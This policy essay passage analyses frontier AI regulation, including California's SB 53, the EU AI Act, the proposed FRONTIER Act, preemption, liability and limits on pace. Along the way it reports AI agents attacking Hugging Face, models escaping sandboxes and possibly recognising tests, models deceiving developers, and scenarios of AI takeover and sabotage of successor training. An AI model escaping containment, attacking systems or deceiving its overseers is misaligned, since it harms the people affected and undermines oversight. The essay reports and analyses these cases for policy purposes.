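| A licence or a power to halt | EU AI Act (withdrawal only); the FRONTIER Act, if passed | Months of lost benefits when officials are wrong | Strong evidence about a particular model, or about most models for a general licence | Removes the reward for rushing a model that officials would stop |
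| Limits on the pace of development | Proposals only | A year or more of delayed benefits, and part of the lead over rivals | A substantial chance of catastrophe that extra time would reduce | Removes much of it among the developers covered |

A law can combine several of these requirements, and the stricter ones depend on the milder ones. For example, officials can't order a company to switch off a model that caused an incident if they never hear about the incident.

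### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

A disclosure law makes a developer publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

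Publishing a plan lets customers, journalists and officials compare what a developer does with what it promised, and the law can punish a broken promise. But publishing doesn't make a model safer, and the developer largely chooses what to promise. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, a large developer could significantly change its framework if it published a justification within 30 days. Such a rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic explained its decision.

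Incident reports are most useful for accidents that would otherwise stay secret. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face about a day after discovering their role, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have changed little. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. When a model escapes its sandbox and damages nothing outside the company, there is no outside victim to report it, even though other developers may have the same flaw in their systems.

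Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out. A June draft of the federal bill would have protected staff and contractors who report "AI violations". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes these as any breach of federal law on developing, deploying or operating AI. Under that definition, the draft would not have protected an employee who reported a reckless but legal practice, so each new safety duty would also widen the protection for whistleblowers.

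Disclosure imposes little burden, so a plausible danger is enough to justify it. But disclosure also has little effect on the race, because rivals may not believe a published plan.

### Audits

An independent auditor with access to a developer's records and systems can tell whether staff follow the developer's published plan, which outsiders can't learn from the plan itself. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring audits from 2028.

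In a compliance audit, auditors check whether a developer did what its framework says, while in an adequacy assessment they judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised very little could pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy assessment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the federal bill would require only compliance audits of large developers, but would have licensed organisations judge whether the safety practices of the very largest are adequate.

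Auditors also need a reason to report bad news. The bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Under the bill, a licensed organisation can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. That gives it a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. Having the regulator assign auditors would reduce the conflict of interest further.

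The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors. Altman, Amodei and Musk signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP reports that the accord does not rule out later regulation. Because it is voluntary, a company can abandon it when a rival pulls ahead, which is when competition most threatens the company's precautions.

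### Testing by the government and approval before release

Government testers can know things that private auditors don't, such as classified details of how weapons work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The June draft would have given the centre a legal basis. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* puts the proposed budget at $100 million a year for three years. But the centre's guidelines would have been voluntary, and a developer can ignore a bad test result that carries no consequences.

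Test results have more legal force under the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can test a model itself and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for a single violation. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

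Approval regulation would require a developer to get permission before selling a model. In the United States, a drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration before it starts testing a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company can't sell the drug until its trials have persuaded the agency that the drug is safe and works. The great strength of this system is that it makes companies produce evidence. If developers could sell a model until somebody proved it dangerous, they would have a reason not to look for dangers.

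In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug licensing would work badly for frontier models. Unlike a pill, a model keeps changing after its release. Nobody has a complete list of the harms AI might cause, whereas drug regulators know roughly what to look for. A model can also hurt people who have never used it, while a dangerous drug mainly hurts those who take it. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these problems.

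A licence could still work for open-weight releases above a capability threshold, because approving one fixed set of parameters is like approving a drug. Officials could base the decision on tests of a copy of the model that has no safeguards.

Licensing every frontier model would require much stronger evidence of danger, because harmless models would have to wait too. Regulators may also delay them for too long, because an official who approves a model that then helps a terrorist has made a mistake everyone can see. But patients who die because an official held up a model that would have helped to find a cure will probably never know about the delay.

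### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act includes nearly every step on this scale short of a general licence or a limit on pace. It grew out of the June draft, the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages. Obernolte and Trahan split that draft into 11 bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its duties increase with a developer's size:

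- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a compliance audit every year.
- Very large developers would also admit a licensed organisation for continuing assessment, with access to unredacted records at any time.

A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it lasted. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, which is very little time for an office that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out this weakness and notes that the bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce power over models that a company uses only internally.

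If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million for a single violation lasting 90 days, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

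The safeguards against abuse are good, but the bill is vague about how likely the disaster must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose that suspending a model for 45 days would cost the public $1 billion. If the feared attack would do $2 billion of damage, the order is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 50 percentage points. If the attack could kill 1.3 million people, lowering the chance by one in 13,000 is enough. Setting a single minimum probability for all orders would therefore be a mistake, but the bill could require the Secretary to weigh the probability of a disaster against the loss it would cause.

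Assessors must judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet this standard without taking every worthwhile precaution. For example, a model with $50 billion of expected benefits and $10 billion of expected catastrophic losses would pass, even if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve those losses. Under a better test, assessors would also judge whether each further precaution was worth its cost.

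The definition of catastrophic risk sets a better baseline for marginal risk. It excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that an earlier chatbot also gave it.

The bill would let officials learn about far more incidents than they could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm. These include losing control of a model and a model deceiving its own developer. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a loss of control. But the damage fell far short of $1 billion, so the Secretary could have suspended the model only by finding that something much worse might follow.

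An order to stop an AI system is useful only if the company can stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep that ability and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in committee, with no action since its introduction. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped that month for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill after the elections. Lau and colleagues report that her version would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems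 help to build their successors with little human involvement. She published a summary on 19 November, but no revised text had appeared a week later. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Should federal law displace state laws?

Preemption occurs when a federal law prevents states from enforcing their own rules on the same subject. The June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. The narrower July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI, protect minors and enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

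Supporters of preemption want one rule for a national market. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, told MeriTalk that a patchwork of fifty state laws would let China pull ahead. Externalities are also a good argument for a single rule. A model built in California can hurt people in Ohio, so no single state has enough reason to prevent all the harm. A state might also impose a costly rule that mostly burdens people elsewhere.

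Opponents don't trust Congress to keep its rule up to date. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said of the June draft, "The Obernolte-Trahan bill replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state measures in court. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

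The legislators had some reason to fear litigation, since even the draft's effect on existing laws was disputed. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws such as Illinois' SB 315. But Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal, and the office wrote in its summary of the July bill that the clause is aimed at those laws.

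In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the July bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted states to keep their laws until the federal replacements were ready. The bill would give large developers at least a year to publish a framework. If state laws lapsed immediately, no American law would require one during that time.

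Under Trahan's November summary, the federal rule would become a floor, and states could keep stricter laws. This would burden developers less than the word "patchwork" suggests. A company that has to report an incident to one state within 15 days and to another within three can report to both within three. Real conflicts arise when obeying one state means disobeying another, or when each state demands its own audit of the same work. Congress could override rules that conflict or duplicate one another and keep those that are merely stricter. A single federal authority makes more sense for emergency shutdowns, because states could easily issue contradictory orders about the same model.

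A ceiling would also leave states to regulate mainly the companies that use models, and weak rules for those companies can make products less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari analyze a theoretical market in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If the law sets a low safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer may invest less because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference.

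Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies contribute to a product's safety and customers pay for safety, so that each company earns 1 for every point of safety in the finished product. Each company's cost is the square of its own contribution, divided by 20. Without a law, each company contributes 10 points, so the product has 20 points of safety. Each company earns 20 and spends 5, which leaves it with 15.

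Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 18 points. The developer can contribute nothing and still earn 18, because the specialist has to supply all 18 points. The specialist spends 16.2 to do this and keeps 1.8, which is still better than leaving the market. The law has therefore lowered safety from 20 points to 18. If it also required the developer to contribute 10 points, safety would return to 20.

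The effect occurs only if the standard is close to or below what the companies would have achieved anyway, the standard applies only to the specialist, and the developer can shift the work. If the companies would have done almost nothing without a law, even a weak standard helps. The model is therefore an argument only against weak rules for specialists alone. Laufer and colleagues find that strong enough standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

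### Liability and insurance

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay when those precautions fail. Under a negligence rule, a victim must show that the company didn't take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to combine AI liability rules with mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt dangerous models, according to Lau and colleagues.

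Liability works well when victims can identify who hurt them, prove how it happened and collect damages. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can do all three. Victims of a biological attack could do hardly any of this, because investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, and bankruptcy would limit what the developer paid.

Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a careless practice carries a 1% annual chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. To make the developer account for that harm, a court would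 have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident happens on average only once in a hundred years.

The method is logical, but a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 100,000. It also works only if a smaller accident usually comes before the catastrophe and reveals the same carelessness. And $10 billion is more than many companies could pay.

Compulsory insurance would supply some of the money and give insurers a reason to check precautions. But insurers need records of past losses to set a fair price, and they stay solvent by covering many losses that don't happen together. Frontier AI has few loss records, and a flaw in one popular model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day.

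The American nuclear industry offers one model for sharing such losses. Each plant buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar fund would encourage frontier developers to police each other, as a jointly owned insurer would. The nuclear system also caps what operators owe, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents.

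Liability and insurance are therefore good replacements for detailed rules about ordinary accidents, but for catastrophes they can only supplement a power to prevent the harm.

### Limits on the pace of development

The strictest proposals restrict how fast developers may advance, even if no one has shown that a particular model is dangerous. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

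Delaying all the growth expected from AI by a year would cost between $300 billion and $2.4 trillion over a decade, by the arithmetic used earlier for a three-month delay. To break even, the delay would have to cut the chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of Americans by 0.09 to 0.7 percentage points. These estimates leave out delayed cures and any harm from losing the lead over China.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four less permanent options, which it calls tentative:

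1. **A pause.** Developers would stop improving frontier models for a while and could use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Developers would have to use, for example, 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
3. **A lag.** Developers could use AI for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
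4. **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, which might have to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Requiring publication is a clever way to enforce the second option. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company that did the latter would have to pay for it and then share the results with its rivals. The drawback is that safety researchers need to study a company's latest methods, and publishing their work could reveal those methods.

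The lag has the most effect when AI is speeding up research quickly. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to object. The rule would also delay the point when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage its successor's training.

The AI Futures Project prefers the cap on risk in principle, because a company could comply by making its systems safer instead of slowing development. In its example, the cap lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Both figures cover the period between AI that can do all programming and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The 75% risk and the 18 months in Gan's racing scenario come from this example. Under a cap of 1% a month, three companies that each used the full allowance for 18 months would run a combined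 risk of about 42%. If the cap stretched the period to 30 months, the combined risk could reach 60%, so a monthly limit needs a limit on the total as well. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

Any of these options would weaken the race among American developers if it covered work inside their laboratories. None would directly bind Chinese developers, though the AI Futures Project expects them to slow down somewhat too.

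### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, the time in which a rival might catch up. The answer depends on how productive safety research is. In his model, a delay without such research can even do harm, because people are exposed for longer to the AI models that already exist.

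Gan builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's figures. Without any safety research, the most capable model at the end of the period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

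One policy can keep them if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The company first spends a year only on safety research, then develops AI along the same path as before, one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

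Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and would get no service for the first 30 months. A company with no sales for that long would need somebody else to pay for its chips. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version with seven and a half months of initial research would reduce five-year value by only 4.1%.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best because what researchers learn then protects every later model. Waiting about nine months is better if more capable models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early lessons become obsolete, but even then it only lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%.

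All these percentages rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project offered its 75% and 40% as examples and said it was highly uncertain. Gan assumed that the 40% outcome was equivalent to a one-year pause, then worked backwards from the two figures to find how productive safety research would have to be. He writes that his numbers "are not estimates". Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

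Whether the policy is worthwhile depends heavily on the starting risk. If that risk were 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same policy would lower it to about 0.3%. Customers would lose as much as before, but the risk would fall by less than five percentage points instead of 67.

The productivity of safety research matters as much, and existing tests provide only weak evidence of it. At its usual level of effort, Gan's hypothetical company halves the danger about every eight months. The rate at which Anthropic's models broke out of a weakened sandbox halved about every six weeks between June and November 2026. If the risk of catastrophe fell that fast, a short delay could greatly reduce it. But the test measured only one kind of misbehaviour, and the models may have recognised it as a test. A regulator would need evidence that such improvements also hold outside tests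 and in more capable models before it could promise the public anything like Gan's 8%.
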